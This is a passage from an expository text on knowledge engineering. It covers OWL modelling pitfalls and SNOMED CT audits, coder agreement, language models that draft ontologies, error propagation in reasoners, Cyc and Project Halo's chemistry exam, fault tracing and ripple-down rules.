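| Symbol | OWL keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊑ B | A SubClassOf B | every A is a B |
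| A ≡ B | A EquivalentTo B | every A is a B, and every B is an A |
| A ⊓ B | A and B | things that are both |
| ∃p.A | p some A | things that p relates to at least one A |
| ∀p.A | p only A | things that p relates to nothing except As |

Seyed, Rector and colleagues give a small example in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*. In SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for coding health records, a "heart structure" is a whole heart or any part of one, such as the myocardium, the heart's muscular wall.

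```
MyocardiumStructure  ⊑  HeartStructure
EntireHeart          ⊑  HeartStructure

Carditis     ≡  Inflammation ⊓ ∃locatedIn.HeartStructure
Myocarditis  ≡  Inflammation ⊓ ∃locatedIn.MyocardiumStructure
Pancarditis  ≡  Inflammation ⊓ ∃locatedIn.EntireHeart
```

Nobody has written that myocarditis is a kind of carditis. One common way for a reasoner to find the link is to look for a counterexample:

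1. Suppose a case of myocarditis is not a case of carditis.
2. By definition, it is an inflammation located in a myocardium structure.
3. Every myocardium structure is a heart structure, so the inflammation is located in a heart structure.
4. That makes it carditis, which contradicts the first step.

The reasoner therefore adds the link. The same test for pancarditis, which is inflammation throughout the heart, produces no contradiction, because an inflammation may affect only a patch of muscle. So the reasoner correctly does not classify myocarditis as a type of pancarditis.

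The line for carditis needs the ≡ sign. With ⊑ instead, it would state what every carditis involves but not what is enough to make something a carditis, so the reasoner could not classify myocarditis as one. *What is the abdomen?* (Brown, Gao and Clunie, 2021) explains that a class with such an incomplete definition is called "primitive" in SNOMED CT.

### Four statements that go wrong

Suppose a pharmacist wants a class for medicines whose active ingredients are all penicillins, and the engineer writes "only":

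```
PenicillinMedicine  EquivalentTo  Medicine and (hasActiveIngredient only Penicillin)
Placebo             EquivalentTo  Medicine and not (hasActiveIngredient some Thing)

derived:  Placebo SubClassOf PenicillinMedicine
```

A placebo meets the definition "contains only penicillins" because it has no active ingredients, and so has none other than penicillins. In everyday English, the phrase implies that there is at least one penicillin, so a pharmacist reading the definition aloud would probably approve it. The engineer has to add "and (hasActiveIngredient some Penicillin)" to require at least one.

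The second mistake is to leave out something too obvious to mention. An engineer makes Pig and Calf subclasses of FarmAnimal, and a clerk enters the animal with ear tag 417 once as a pig and once as a calf. The reasoner should report a contradiction, but it doesn't, because in OWL two classes may overlap unless the ontology declares them disjoint. Seyed and colleagues found no such declarations in SNOMED CT, even between an entire organ and a part of that organ, although SNOMED CT's scheme assumes that nothing can be both.

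The third mistake involves a property's *domain*, the class of things that can have the property. A hospital wants an alert if anyone except a physician prescribes a drug, so the engineer gives "prescribes" the domain Physician:

```
prescribes  Domain  Physician
Lee  prescribes  amoxicillin

derived:  Lee is a Physician
```

An OWL reasoner uses the first line to infer that Lee is a physician, even if Lee is a nurse. A programmer would expect the line to reject the entry in that case. If Nurse and Physician are disjoint and the record identifies Lee as a nurse, the reasoner finds a contradiction but cannot determine whether the job title, the prescription or the domain is wrong. Engineers usually write data checks in a separate language, such as SHACL.

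The fourth mistake is to treat a part as a kind. A toe is part of a foot, and the engineer records this with the link that is most readily available:

```
Toe             SubClassOf    Foot
ToeAmputation   EquivalentTo  Amputation and (site some Toe)
FootAmputation  EquivalentTo  Amputation and (site some Foot)

derived:  ToeAmputation SubClassOf FootAmputation
```

A search for patients who have lost a foot will now include those who have lost a toe. The mistake is easy to make because the same pattern often gives the right answer. An operation on a toe is an operation on the foot, and a disease of a heart valve is a heart disease. A formal definition has to state whether a term covers the parts or only the whole. Seyed and colleagues point out that medical language leaves the reader to work this out.

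SNOMED CT handles this with three classes for each body part. EntireFoot is the whole foot, FootPart is any smaller part of one, and FootStructure covers both. The toe goes under FootPart. The site of an operation on the foot is FootStructure, while the site of a foot amputation is EntireFoot. This needs only very simple logic, but it adds two classes for each body part, and an author who picks FootStructure for the amputation brings the error back.

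The alternative is to make "part of" a property and add a rule that whatever is located in a part is also located in the whole. This rule needs exceptions for amputations and for diseases such as pancarditis, but users can ask directly for the parts of an organ. Seyed and colleagues compared several versions and found in preliminary tests that one using "or" in its definitions took the longest to classify.

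Authors have also used the structure classes for other purposes. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, a guide for the vocabulary's authors, describes one example. Tissue around the kidney was placed under "kidney structure" so that an abscess there would count as a kidney abscess, although this tissue is not part of the kidney. If an engineer added the seemingly harmless statement that every kidney structure is a kidney or part of one, the reasoner would wrongly infer that this tissue is too. SNOMED International considers such variations undesirable and plans to remove them.

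### A blank allergy field

If Ann's record does not mention penicillin, a typical database query treats the missing entry as a "no". OWL uses the open-world assumption, under which a statement not known to be true is unknown rather than false.

| Ann's record | Database: is she allergic? | OWL reasoner: is she allergic? |
|---|---|---|
| lists a penicillin allergy | yes | yes |
| does not mention penicillin | no | unknown |
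| states that she is not allergic | no | no |

If an engineer defines the class of patients who can safely take penicillin as "Patient and not (allergicTo some Penicillin)", the class will not include Ann until somebody records that she has no allergy. A default rule would let the program assume that she is not allergic. The open-world assumption also limits the placebo error to medicines known to have no ingredients. A medicine with no recorded ingredients is not classified as a penicillin medicine.

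Neither convention recovers what the paper chart may have shown. A nurse might have written "no known allergies" after asking Ann, or left the line blank because Ann was unconscious. If the engineer imports only the allergies listed, the two cases become identical. Changing "no known allergies" to "not allergic" would overstate what the nurse knew, since Ann may never have taken penicillin. The engineer needs a separate entry for the question asked and the patient's answer.

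### OntoClean's tests for subclass links

*Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* discusses several misuses of the subclass link, including treating a part as a kind. Here are five of them, with examples from a farm.

| Misuse | Faulty link | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Part for kind | Roof under Barn | a roof is not a barn |
| Member for subclass | Landrace under Breed | Rosie is a Landrace pig, but she is not a breed |
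| Material for kind | Wall under Concrete | the concrete is still there after someone knocks the wall down |
| Two senses of one word | Farm under both Land and Business | the business can be sold without the land |
| Grouping by use | Heater under BarnEquipment | many heaters are not in barns |

Guarino and Welty's OntoClean method looks for such faults by labelling each class with "metaproperties" (properties of the class itself) and checking the labels against a set of rules. It relies mainly on three ideas from philosophy.

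*Rigidity* concerns whether members can leave the class and still exist. Pig is rigid because a pig cannot stop being a pig, while Livestock is "anti-rigid" because any livestock animal could stop being livestock. OntoClean does not allow an anti-rigid class above a rigid one, so Pig cannot be a subclass of Livestock. Such a link would classify every wild pig as livestock, even though it looks natural on a farm. Defining livestock as animals that somebody keeps on a farm solves the problem, because each pig then belongs to the class only while it meets the definition.

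*Identity* concerns what makes something the same thing. Nine to ten on Monday and nine to ten on Tuesday are different intervals but the same duration, so an interval is not a kind of duration. *Unity* concerns what makes parts a whole. A lake is a whole with a boundary, whereas an amount of water need not be, so a lake consists of water but is not a kind of water.

These tests find links that mix up different sorts of thing, but not missing links or medically wrong links between two classes of the same sort. People also have to agree on the labels before they can use the tests.

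*Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis* argues that the rigidity rule is false as stated, because an anti-rigid class can contain a rigid one as a matter of fact. If every pig happened to live on a farm, for example, every pig would be livestock. The rule holds only for subclass links that are meant to be true in all circumstances. Engineers usually intend their links this way, since they want the ontology to work for future animals too. The paper also finds that labelling a class as having some identity or unity condition is useless, because only a particular condition, such as the one that separates intervals from durations, restricts where the class can go in the hierarchy.

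### What auditors found in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT has about 370,000 concepts, and a reasoner builds much of its hierarchy from their definitions. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) reported errors in the hierarchy and confusion between subclass links and other relations, mostly "part of".

In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) examined how SNOMED CT classified common diagnoses that two practical projects needed. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It did not classify a heart attack as ischaemic heart disease (heart disease caused by poor blood supply).

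Most of the problems came from faults that the reasoner had spread through the hierarchy. To confirm a suspected cause, Rector and colleagues changed it, ran the reasoner again and checked that the intended links moved and no others did. In many cases they could not have found the cause without a reasoner. Because the reasoner also spread corrections, one correction could repair many classes. The study was exploratory, and the researchers chose concepts for their usefulness, so it does not provide an error rate.

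A clinician choosing a code might never notice a wrong link several levels above it, but a researcher's search follows every link. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on the records of about seven million American patients. It uses links that experts had confirmed as faulty in earlier studies and that were still in the September 2023 edition.

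| Search | Fault | Patients found | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of knee | osteoarthritis of knee missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Superficial injury of pelvic region | abrasion missing | 4 | 4,616 |
| Traumatic blister | infected blister of trunk missing | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Finding of trachea | findings in trachea and bronchi wrongly included | 155,451 | 51,197 |

The search for knee arthritis found only 7 per cent of the patients it should have. A competency question about knee arthritis would reveal the shortfall if someone knew roughly how many patients to expect. The missing link between osteoarthritis and arthritis may have been deliberate, since doctors often describe osteoarthritis as degeneration rather than inflammation. Even so, a researcher who uses "arthritis" in its everyday sense will miss most of the patients.

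Hao and colleagues report that the share of patients a search loses because of missing links ranges from almost none to almost all. They also report that the effect is statistically significant, but this is not very informative, because a missing link can only remove patients from a search. The total number of missing links is unknown. In one of the earlier studies, a program suggested 3,228 candidates and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, which implies that this method alone found nearly 2,900 missing links.

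### Repairs, and three meanings of "abdomen"

SNOMED CT's maintainers have fixed many of the reported faults. Hao and colleagues found that 368 of the 812 missing links confirmed by the earlier studies were no longer missing in the September 2023 edition. Of the 67 wrong links found in the March 2022 edition, 19 were gone. These figures do not give a rate of repair, because some of the missing links had been known for much longer than others.

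One larger repair began with the word "abdomen". Brown and colleagues list seven meanings, which differ over whether the abdomen includes the pelvis, the walls and the organs. Among reference works, the MeSH vocabulary used to index medical literature excludes the pelvis, while the Foundational Model of Anatomy includes it. SNOMED CT had used the word for several of these meanings, so definitions that relied on the word could place a disorder in the wrong region.

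The team gave each important meaning its own class with explicit boundaries. After every change they ran the reasoner, checked which disorders and procedures had moved, and corrected the definitions. After the first changes were released, an outside expert in medical imaging pointed out that they did not suit scans. A scan of the abdomen covers a horizontal slice of the body that includes the lower chest, so the team added another set of classes.

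Three classes now have similar short names. "Abdomen" includes the contents of the pelvis, "abdomen proper" excludes them, and "cross-sectional abdomen" is the region in a scan. The maintainers gave the plain word to the most common clinical meaning. They had considered attaching it to several classes and having software ask the user to choose, but that would have relied on every developer to display the choice clearly. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the chosen meaning becomes the default, so a doctor with the narrower meaning in mind may record the wider one without noticing.

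Another change is incomplete. The SNOMED International guide, which follows the January 2026 edition of the authors' rules, states that the published "part of" links need much more work and do not yet affect the reasoner.

### When people choose different codes

A correct hierarchy is of little use if two people record the same illness under different classes. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) asked two medically trained people to code 20 short clinical texts in English. Two coding experts then prepared reference answers for 231 phrases from these texts.

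| Who chose the same codes as the experts | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Both coders | 50 |
| Only the first | 39 |
| Only the second | 50 |
| Neither | 92 |

In 17 of the last 92 cases, the two coders agreed with each other but not with the experts. In all, the coders agreed with each other on 67 phrases, or 29 per cent. This count is strict because choosing one extra code made the whole phrase a mismatch.

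Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to "human issues" such as haste or unfamiliar abbreviations. One coder took "MVT" for a multivitamin when it stood for three cancer drugs. The researchers blamed the ontology in only 22 of 247 attributions, but they never asked the coders for their reasons. They also counted failed searches as human issues, although the search tool could find the code for "intractable pain" only if the user typed a wildcard.

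Agreement can be much higher. In *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025), six people with clinical backgrounds coded 272 hospital discharge notes. They followed a written policy, met weekly to discuss difficult cases and coded some disputed notes again. Their average agreement was 0.85, where 1 means two people found the same concepts and gave them the same codes. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 29 per cent, because the project used other texts, fewer branches of SNOMED CT and a more lenient measure. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions, which a project can fix.

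Some classes are hard to distinguish even with a policy. Davidson and colleagues examined a handful of phrases, mostly the word "stable", that occurred 238 times in the notes. The coders chose "patient's condition stable" 206 times and "symptom not changed" 20 times. The three best programs in a competition on these notes never identified "symptom not changed" correctly. The winning program scored 0.42 on a stricter measure that gives rare concepts the same weight as common ones. Newer systems may do better, since the competition ended in March 2024, but none can learn a distinction that the coders did not make consistently.

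### Language models as ontology builders

Language models can now do much of the drafting. In a single case study, *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Le, Abel and Gouspillou (2026) used them to help build an ontology of vehicle buyers and their circumstances, and report that this sped up the work considerably. Two other projects, one starting from experts' judgements and one from scientific papers, measured the accuracy of their results.

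Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, wanted to link concepts in different classification systems when one is essential to the other. Four people judged 973 pairs and were unanimous on only 22 per cent. They had been rating importance on a scale from "critical" to "irrelevant", but they understood those words differently. Over about 50 hours of discussion, they switched to a frequency scale and counted a concept as essential only if it was *always* necessary. By this definition, spoken communication is essential to mentoring but written communication is not.

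The researchers then gave language models the new definition, guidelines and worked examples. The score below is F1, which is high only when a judge finds most of the essential pairs and includes few non-essential ones.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| The four people before their discussions | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one-sentence instruction | 0.76 |
| The same model with guidelines from the discussions | 0.85 |
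| Best result after further tuning and examples | 0.97 |

The result does not show that the model outperformed experts at the same task, because the experts were scored before they had agreed on what "essential" meant, while the final model benefited from that agreement. A fair comparison would have the experts judge new pairs using the finished guidelines. Still, the result shows that a model can apply a clear definition consistently once people have worked one out.

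The new definition may also have changed what the labels measured. Resuscitation is critical to a lifeguard's job but only sometimes necessary, so it could count as essential on the first scale and not on the second. Itoku and colleagues measured how well the model reproduced the agreed labels. That cannot show whether the labels still captured what the organisation wanted to know.

*Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) is based on papers about materials for fusion reactors. People built the ontology from the literature and interviews with scientists. When experts tried to record real findings with the first version, they could not express everything they needed without ambiguity, so the team revised it. The language models had to turn passages into knowledge graphs (networks of facts)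 using the ontology's classes and properties.

To score a graph, Sbodio and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn it into the correct one:

```
error =  cost of correcting the model's graph
         ------------------------------------------------------
         cost of deleting it + cost of building the correct one
```

If deleting the model's graph would take 10 units of editing and building the correct one 12, a graph that takes 2 units to correct has an error of 2/22, or about 0.09. The team tried 168 combinations of models and instructions on 111 passages.

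| Best result | Passages with error up to 0.1 | Passages with error up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without worked examples | 15.3% | 36.0% |
| With worked examples | 45.9% | 67.6% |

The results without examples are even weaker than they look. Fourteen of the 111 passages contained nothing relevant, so a model that always returned an empty answer would apparently score 12.6 per cent, which is exactly what several combinations scored.

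All six models were openly available and well behind the best current systems, so newer models would probably score higher. But the reported scores may also be too high, for two reasons. The best of 168 combinations will tend to score better on the passages used to select it than on new ones. The experts also produced the correct graphs by editing a model's drafts, and may have left some of its choices unchanged.

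A scientist needs 30 to 90 minutes to extract the data from a paper. The program needs a few minutes, not including the time to check its output. It displays each result beside the passage it came from, which makes checking easier. This check is necessary because data can comply with the ontology and still be wrong. For example, one passage gives binding energies of 1.43, 0.73 and 0.41 electronvolts for oxygen, nitrogen and carbon. A graph that swapped the values for nitrogen and carbon would still comply with the ontology, and somebody would have to read the passage to notice the error.

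## Where errors surface when a program reasons from the knowledge base

Two swapped binding energies in a graph do no harm until a program calculates with them. Even a reasoner that works perfectly can turn one false statement into many false conclusions, because correct reasoning guarantees true conclusions only if the knowledge base is true.

### How correct reasoning spreads a fault

A program applies a rule to every case that meets its conditions, including cases the rule's author never considered. If the barn rule were missing its condition about all the pens, a farmer reading it would probably still look for another cause when only one pen was affected, but a program would recommend insulation to every farmer in that situation.

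Reasoners also build conclusions on earlier conclusions, so small errors accumulate. Suppose each rule in a chain is right in 95 per cent of the cases it applies to, and the rules fail independently of one another:

```
 1 rule     0.95      =  95%
 5 rules    0.95^5    ≈  77%
10 rules    0.95^10   ≈  60%
```

An expert who reviewed the ten rules one at a time would find each of them fairly reliable. In practice, rules often fail on the same unusual cases. The program is then right more than 60 per cent of the time overall, but it gets most of those cases wrong.

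People can also recognise an absurd conclusion before they find the mistake behind it, but a reasoning program can reject a conclusion only if it conflicts with something in the knowledge base.

### The rusty car, and Cyc

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat imagined somebody describing a rusty car to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program asks whether there are spots on the body and what colour they are. The user answers that there are reddish-brown spots, and the program diagnoses measles.

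Researchers call this kind of failure brittleness. A brittle program does well on the cases it was built for but fails suddenly on cases slightly outside them. The car is close to this dermatology program's intended cases because the program records only spots and their colour, and the car matches a child with a rash on both.

If an engineer added the condition that the patient is human, the program would still diagnose measles in a child wearing face paint. Schmill (2007), in *Ontologies for reasoning about failures in AI systems*, argues that no designer can list every situation a system will meet, whereas people sometimes recognise that they can't handle a situation and ask for help. A system can be brittle even when the expert's knowledge has been recorded correctly. Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel, who worked on simulated forces for military training, report that models which accurately encode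 a great deal of expert knowledge still perform poorly because they lack common sense. Nobody thinks to elicit this knowledge because the expert shares it with everybody else.

Lenat's answer was to write the shared knowledge down. In 1984 he began Cyc, a knowledge base of everyday facts that other programs could draw on. With its help, a medical program might reason like this:

```
a car is a machine
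no machine is a living thing
only living things catch measles
-> the car does not have measles
```

Cyc's engineers sort such statements into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so a statement can hold in one context but not another. For example, the third line would be wrong for a children's film in which cars fall ill.

The company Cycorp took over the Cyc project in the 1990s. It tried to depend less on trained engineers by developing KRAKEN, a tool for entering knowledge. According to Cycorp, KRAKEN was developed for a US defence research programme and went through three annual evaluations. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. Cyc found commercial users but never became the common foundation for other programs, as he had hoped it would. Developers who want a program to have everyday knowledge now mostly use a language model. One of the few direct comparisons between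 Cyc and smaller knowledge bases came from a chemistry exam.

### Three programs sit a chemistry exam

In the early 2000s Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could tutor students and help scientists. It started with a six-month pilot of Project Halo to test how well existing methods worked. Three teams each had four months to encode about 70 pages of a university-level chemistry textbook. The research institute SRI International led one team, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The other two came from Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise.

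Vulcan then locked the finished systems on its own servers and released an exam that none of the teams had seen. According to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the exam's author was a chemistry professor with long experience of Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which American school students take to earn university credit. The exam had 50 multiple-choice questions and 50 open ones, many in several parts, which made 168 items after the organisers dropped one as out of scope. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that no translation gave away more than the English did. Three chemists independently gave each item up to one mark for the answer and up to one for an explanation in English.

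Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, report the scores.

| | SRI's team | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interpreted the textbook | four chemists, with engineers | engineers | engineers |
| Where they started | sample questions | the textbook | the textbook, then sample questions |
| Existing knowledge they used | a library of general concepts | none | Cyc |
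| Marks for answers | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Marks for explanations | 36% | 32% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent corresponds to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, which is enough for credit at some good universities and slightly above the student average of 2.82. The comparison is rough, because the exam covered only part of the AP syllabus, wrong answers carried no penalty, and people had interpreted the questions for the system. SRI's system scored 70 per cent on multiple choice, 42 per cent on the first set of open questions and 35 per cent on the second, which deliberately went somewhat beyond the syllabus.

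Encoding the textbook cost each team roughly $10,000 a page, or $700,000 in all. SRI's team spent 28 person-months on it:

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Designing the basic representations | 4 |
| Chemists condensing 70 pages into a 35-page list of laws and terms | 6 |
| Engineers encoding about 150 laws and 65 terms | 15 |
| Writing the explanations | 3 |

That is more than eight working days for every page of a textbook whose authors had already organised the subject for beginners.

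Ontoprise's experience suggests how much a text leaves its reader to supply. Its engineers first encoded the pages without looking at Vulcan's 50 sample questions. The resulting knowledge base could handle only about 30 per cent of them, so the engineers revised it until it reached about 70 per cent. The revised program also got about 70 per cent of the new multiple-choice questions right, which shows that the revisions had not merely fitted it to the samples, but it did much worse on the new open questions.

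Only SRI's team included chemists, and both other teams said afterwards that they would use chemists next time. That is sensible, but the result does not show how much the chemists contributed. The teams also differed in almost everything else, and Ontoprise came within five points of SRI without any chemists.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but the organisers found no measurable advantage from the extra knowledge, even on the questions that called for a little common sense. They suspected that the team had been unable to make use of it in the time available. This result counts against the idea that everyday knowledge will help wherever it is available. It is little evidence about brittleness, because every question was about chemistry and none tested how the systems behaved outside that subject.

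### Why the systems lost marks

Before the exam, the teams agreed on a list of ways such systems fail. Afterwards, in an analysis with Noah Friedland as first author, they tried to assign every lost mark to one of these failures. The list was too coarse and imprecise in places, but it let them compare systems built in three different languages. The table below sorts the main problems by the stage at which they could have arisen.

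| Problem | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | gaps on net ionic equations | any of the three |
| False statement | "only positive ions can be Lewis acids" | explication or formalisation |
| Hidden assumption | every ionic equation concerns chemicals in solution | explication |
| No way to compare concepts | the two 3s in 3HNO₃ | none |
| Unsuitable explanation | a correct proof more than 16 pages long | none |
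| Slow reasoning | Cycorp's system was still running at the time limit | none |

SRI's engineers introduced the false statement about Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons). Any chemist would have rejected it. The assumption about solutions is harder to notice, because it held until a question described a chemical heated to 300°C. Barker and colleagues think experts might make such assumptions too, though less often than engineers.

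The last three problems do not fit the stages, because the systems had the necessary knowledge. One question asked about the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃, which counts oxygen atoms, and a 3 in front of the formula, which counts whole molecules. All three systems represented the difference, but none had a method for stating it. Cycorp's system sometimes lost marks for giving two letters as its answer to a multiple-choice question. The third problem is misinterpreting the question, which the exam avoided almost completely by having experts translate the questions. In a later part of the project, untrained users typed their own questions, and *Capturing a Taxonomy of Failures During Automatic Interpretation of Questions* classifies the ways these were misinterpreted.

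Some failures belong partly to the stages and partly outside them. One question that defeated all three systems asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then whether the result was acceptable. A pH below 7 is acidic. The usual formula uses the acid's strength, *Ka*, and its concentration, *C*:

```
usual formula     [H+] = √(Ka × C)
                       = √(1.3×10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵)   ≈ 3.6×10⁻⁸     pH ≈ 7.4

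counting water    [H+] = √(Ka × C + Kw)
                       = √(1.3×10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁴)  ≈ 1.06×10⁻⁷    pH ≈ 6.97
```

An acid cannot make pure water alkaline, so 7.4 must be wrong. The formula ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself produces (*Kw*), which is harmless unless the acid produces even fewer. If an engineer encodes the formula without that condition, the condition has been lost in one of the three stages. The question also asked for an explanation of the unreasonable value. To give one, a system would have to examine its own method of calculation. UT Austin considered the systems' inability to reflect on their own reasoning one of their most intriguing shortcomings.

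### Tracing a wrong answer

An engineer can look for the stage that caused a wrong answer by asking three questions in order:

1. Is the necessary knowledge in the transcript, or whatever other source the team used? If not, the loss happened in elicitation.
2. Is it in the explicated model, with its conditions? If not, the loss happened in explication.
3. Does the code entail it, meaning that it follows logically from what the engineers wrote? If not, the loss happened in formalisation.

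If the answer is yes each time, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the question, the facts the user entered or the reasoner. When the program has stated something false rather than omitted something, the engineer looks for the earliest document that contains the false statement.

Barker and colleagues print enough of their work for a trial run. Their chemists' list includes a law headed "Chemical reaction of two ionic compounds (metathesis reaction)", under which the positive part of each compound joins the negative part of the other. In simplified form, the engineers' code was:

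```
DEFINITION   any reaction between two ionic compounds
             is a metathesis reaction
RESULT       in a metathesis reaction, the positive and
             negative parts of the compounds change partners
```

On the exam, this correctly turned nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide into nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. Now suppose someone asks about copper(II) sulphate and potassium iodide, which were not on the exam. The rules predict copper(II) iodide and potassium sulphate. In a real test tube the copper takes electrons from the iodide, and the products include copper(I) iodide and free iodine. (The complete system also had rules about the transfer of electrons, which might have prevented the mistake.)

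The engineer first has to find the faulty rule, and usually needs a chemist to do it. The people who can recognise a wrong answer seldom know how the program works, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out, so a printout of its execution is no use to them. The engineer can put each step to the chemist as a question about chemistry instead:

- Are copper(II) iodide and potassium sulphate the products? *No.*
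- Do the parts change partners in a metathesis reaction? *Yes.*
- Is this a metathesis reaction? *No.*
- Are both substances ionic compounds? *Yes.*

The definition is at fault, because its condition is true and its conclusion is false. The chemists knew about electron transfer, and the knowledge base defines it elsewhere, so elicitation was not the problem. In the chemists' list, the words in brackets could either limit the law to metathesis reactions or be another name for all reactions between ionic compounds. A chemist would naturally read them the first way, but the code accurately follows the second reading. The condition was therefore lost in explication. Both the list and the code need to be fixed, because correcting only the code would leave the ambiguity for the next person who works from the list.

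This kind of trace is possible only if the middle document exists. Plant and Gamble, in *Methodologies for the development of knowledge-based systems, 1982–2002*, describe three levels of rigour in development. At the lowest, where they place MYCIN and DENDRAL, the running knowledge base is the only complete description of the knowledge. An engineer can then tell that a rule is wrong, but has to guess whether its author misheard the expert, misunderstood the notes or mistyped the code. A wrong answer may also have several causes, so the trace should continue after the first one is found.

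### Checks before anyone relies on the answers

Plant and Gamble distinguish verification, checking whether the developers built the system correctly, from validation, checking whether they built the correct system. The metathesis rule could pass verification against the chemists' list but would fail validation if a chemist tested it with potassium iodide.

Programs can do part of the verification. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviews tools with a built-in model of the kinds of knowledge a task requires. SALT, which was used to collect knowledge about lifts from experts, checks for gaps and inconsistencies while the expert is still filling in the forms. Another tool, MOLE, builds systems for diagnosing faults and suggests corrections when a user marks a diagnosis as wrong. Such tools can detect that a violated constraint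 has no remedy, but they can't detect that a remedy is bad engineering.

The engineer can find false statements by teaching the model back to the expert. Teachback during an interview tests only the engineer's understanding, so this later check should use the written model, and preferably the rules themselves, since they determine what the program does. If the expert reads an English paraphrase instead, the check is reliable only if the paraphrase is accurate. SRI's engineers wrote their paraphrases by hand, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the software ensured that the English matched the code. Their own article illustrates the risk, because its simplified version of the metathesis rule attributes the parts of the second product to the first, although the program evidently got this right. Cyc avoided this problem by generating its English automatically from the formal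 statements, but the graders found the key chemistry buried among trivial steps. An engineer who wants an expert's careful attention may have to write the paraphrases by hand and then check them against the code.

Competency questions test whether the model can answer what its users will ask. The engineer can rerun them after every change, much as SRI's team ran its test cases every day. It helps to include questions on which a rule should *not* fire. The faulty definition would have passed "What forms when nickel nitrate meets sodium hydroxide?" but failed "Which pairs of ionic compounds react in some other way?"

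A team that keeps revising its program to pass the same questions eventually learns little from them, so it also needs cases it has not seen, preferably chosen by someone else. Vulcan's sealed exam was a strict version of this. Even a perfect result has limits. A program that is wrong on 3 per cent of cases still has about a one in 20 chance of getting 100 in a row right:

```
0.97^100 ≈ 0.048
```

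The result applies only to cases like those in the test. Testing the program on a thousand more patients with rashes would not have shown how it responds when given a car.

Project Halo's next phase tried to prevent the engineers' misunderstandings instead of catching them. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that let experts in the sciences enter knowledge themselves. A chemist would be unlikely to write that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, but a chemist on SRI's team did write the ambiguous heading about metathesis.

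### Compton and Jansen on experts' reasons

All these checks assume that an expert can say what is right in general, given a clear enough model. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen came to doubt this while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid hormone tests for a laboratory in Sydney. Experts had little trouble correcting a wrong report and giving a reason. But when the engineers added the reason as a rule, it often also applied to patients whose reports had been right, so they had to add conditions until the rule fitted with the existing ones. As the knowledge base grew, rules became longer and each correction harder to make.

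Compton and Jansen concluded in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1989) that the trouble lay in the nature of experts' reasons. As the University of New South Wales summarises the argument in *Ripple Down Rules*, experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, they justify it in a particular context. A doctor asked why they diagnosed an overactive thyroid mentions whatever distinguishes that diagnosis from the alternative under discussion. If the alternative were different, the doctor would give a different, equally good reason. If so, an engineer who copies the reason into a general rule removes the context that made it correct, and the only safe way to acquire knowledge is case by case.

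Ripple-down rules put this into practice. Each rule is stored with the case that prompted it, and engineers never edit a rule. When the program gives a wrong answer, the expert supplies the right one and picks out a difference between the new case and the stored one. The program adds that difference as an exception to the rule that went wrong. For the barn, three cases might produce:

```
IF huddling AND shivering         THEN insulate             (case 1)
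   EXCEPT IF only one pen         THEN look for a draught   (case 2)
      EXCEPT IF fever             THEN call the vet         (case 3)
```

The adviser never had to define "too cold" or think about the rest of the knowledge base. Each exception can affect only cases that reach the rule above it, so a correction about draughts cannot change the advice on feeding. It could still change the answer to an earlier case that reached the same rule and was answered correctly, so a well-designed program would recheck those cases.

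Ripple-down rules can require the same correction more than once. If every pen has feverish animals, the exception for a single pen does not apply, so the reasoner never reaches the line about fever and the program recommends insulation. The adviser then has to add the correction for fever a second time. A rule base with an explicit concept of illness would have needed only one correction. Ripple-down rules also shorten the tracing test, since each rule leads straight back to a case, but the case does not record the reason for the rule.

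The experience with GARVAN-ES1 supports the method better than it supports the theory. Doctors may know the general rule but leave out conditions that are obvious for the patient in front of them, just as the livestock adviser would if the conversation were about a whole barn. Those omissions would also make their corrections too broad, and adding exceptions would help as much as if the theory were true. The claim that experts can *never* explain how they reached a conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the card-sorting experiment, in which people's stated rules predicted nearly all of 34,408 placements, although those rules were far simpler than a thyroid diagnosis. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask doctors in advance for every exception to a rule and count how many later corrections were already on the list.

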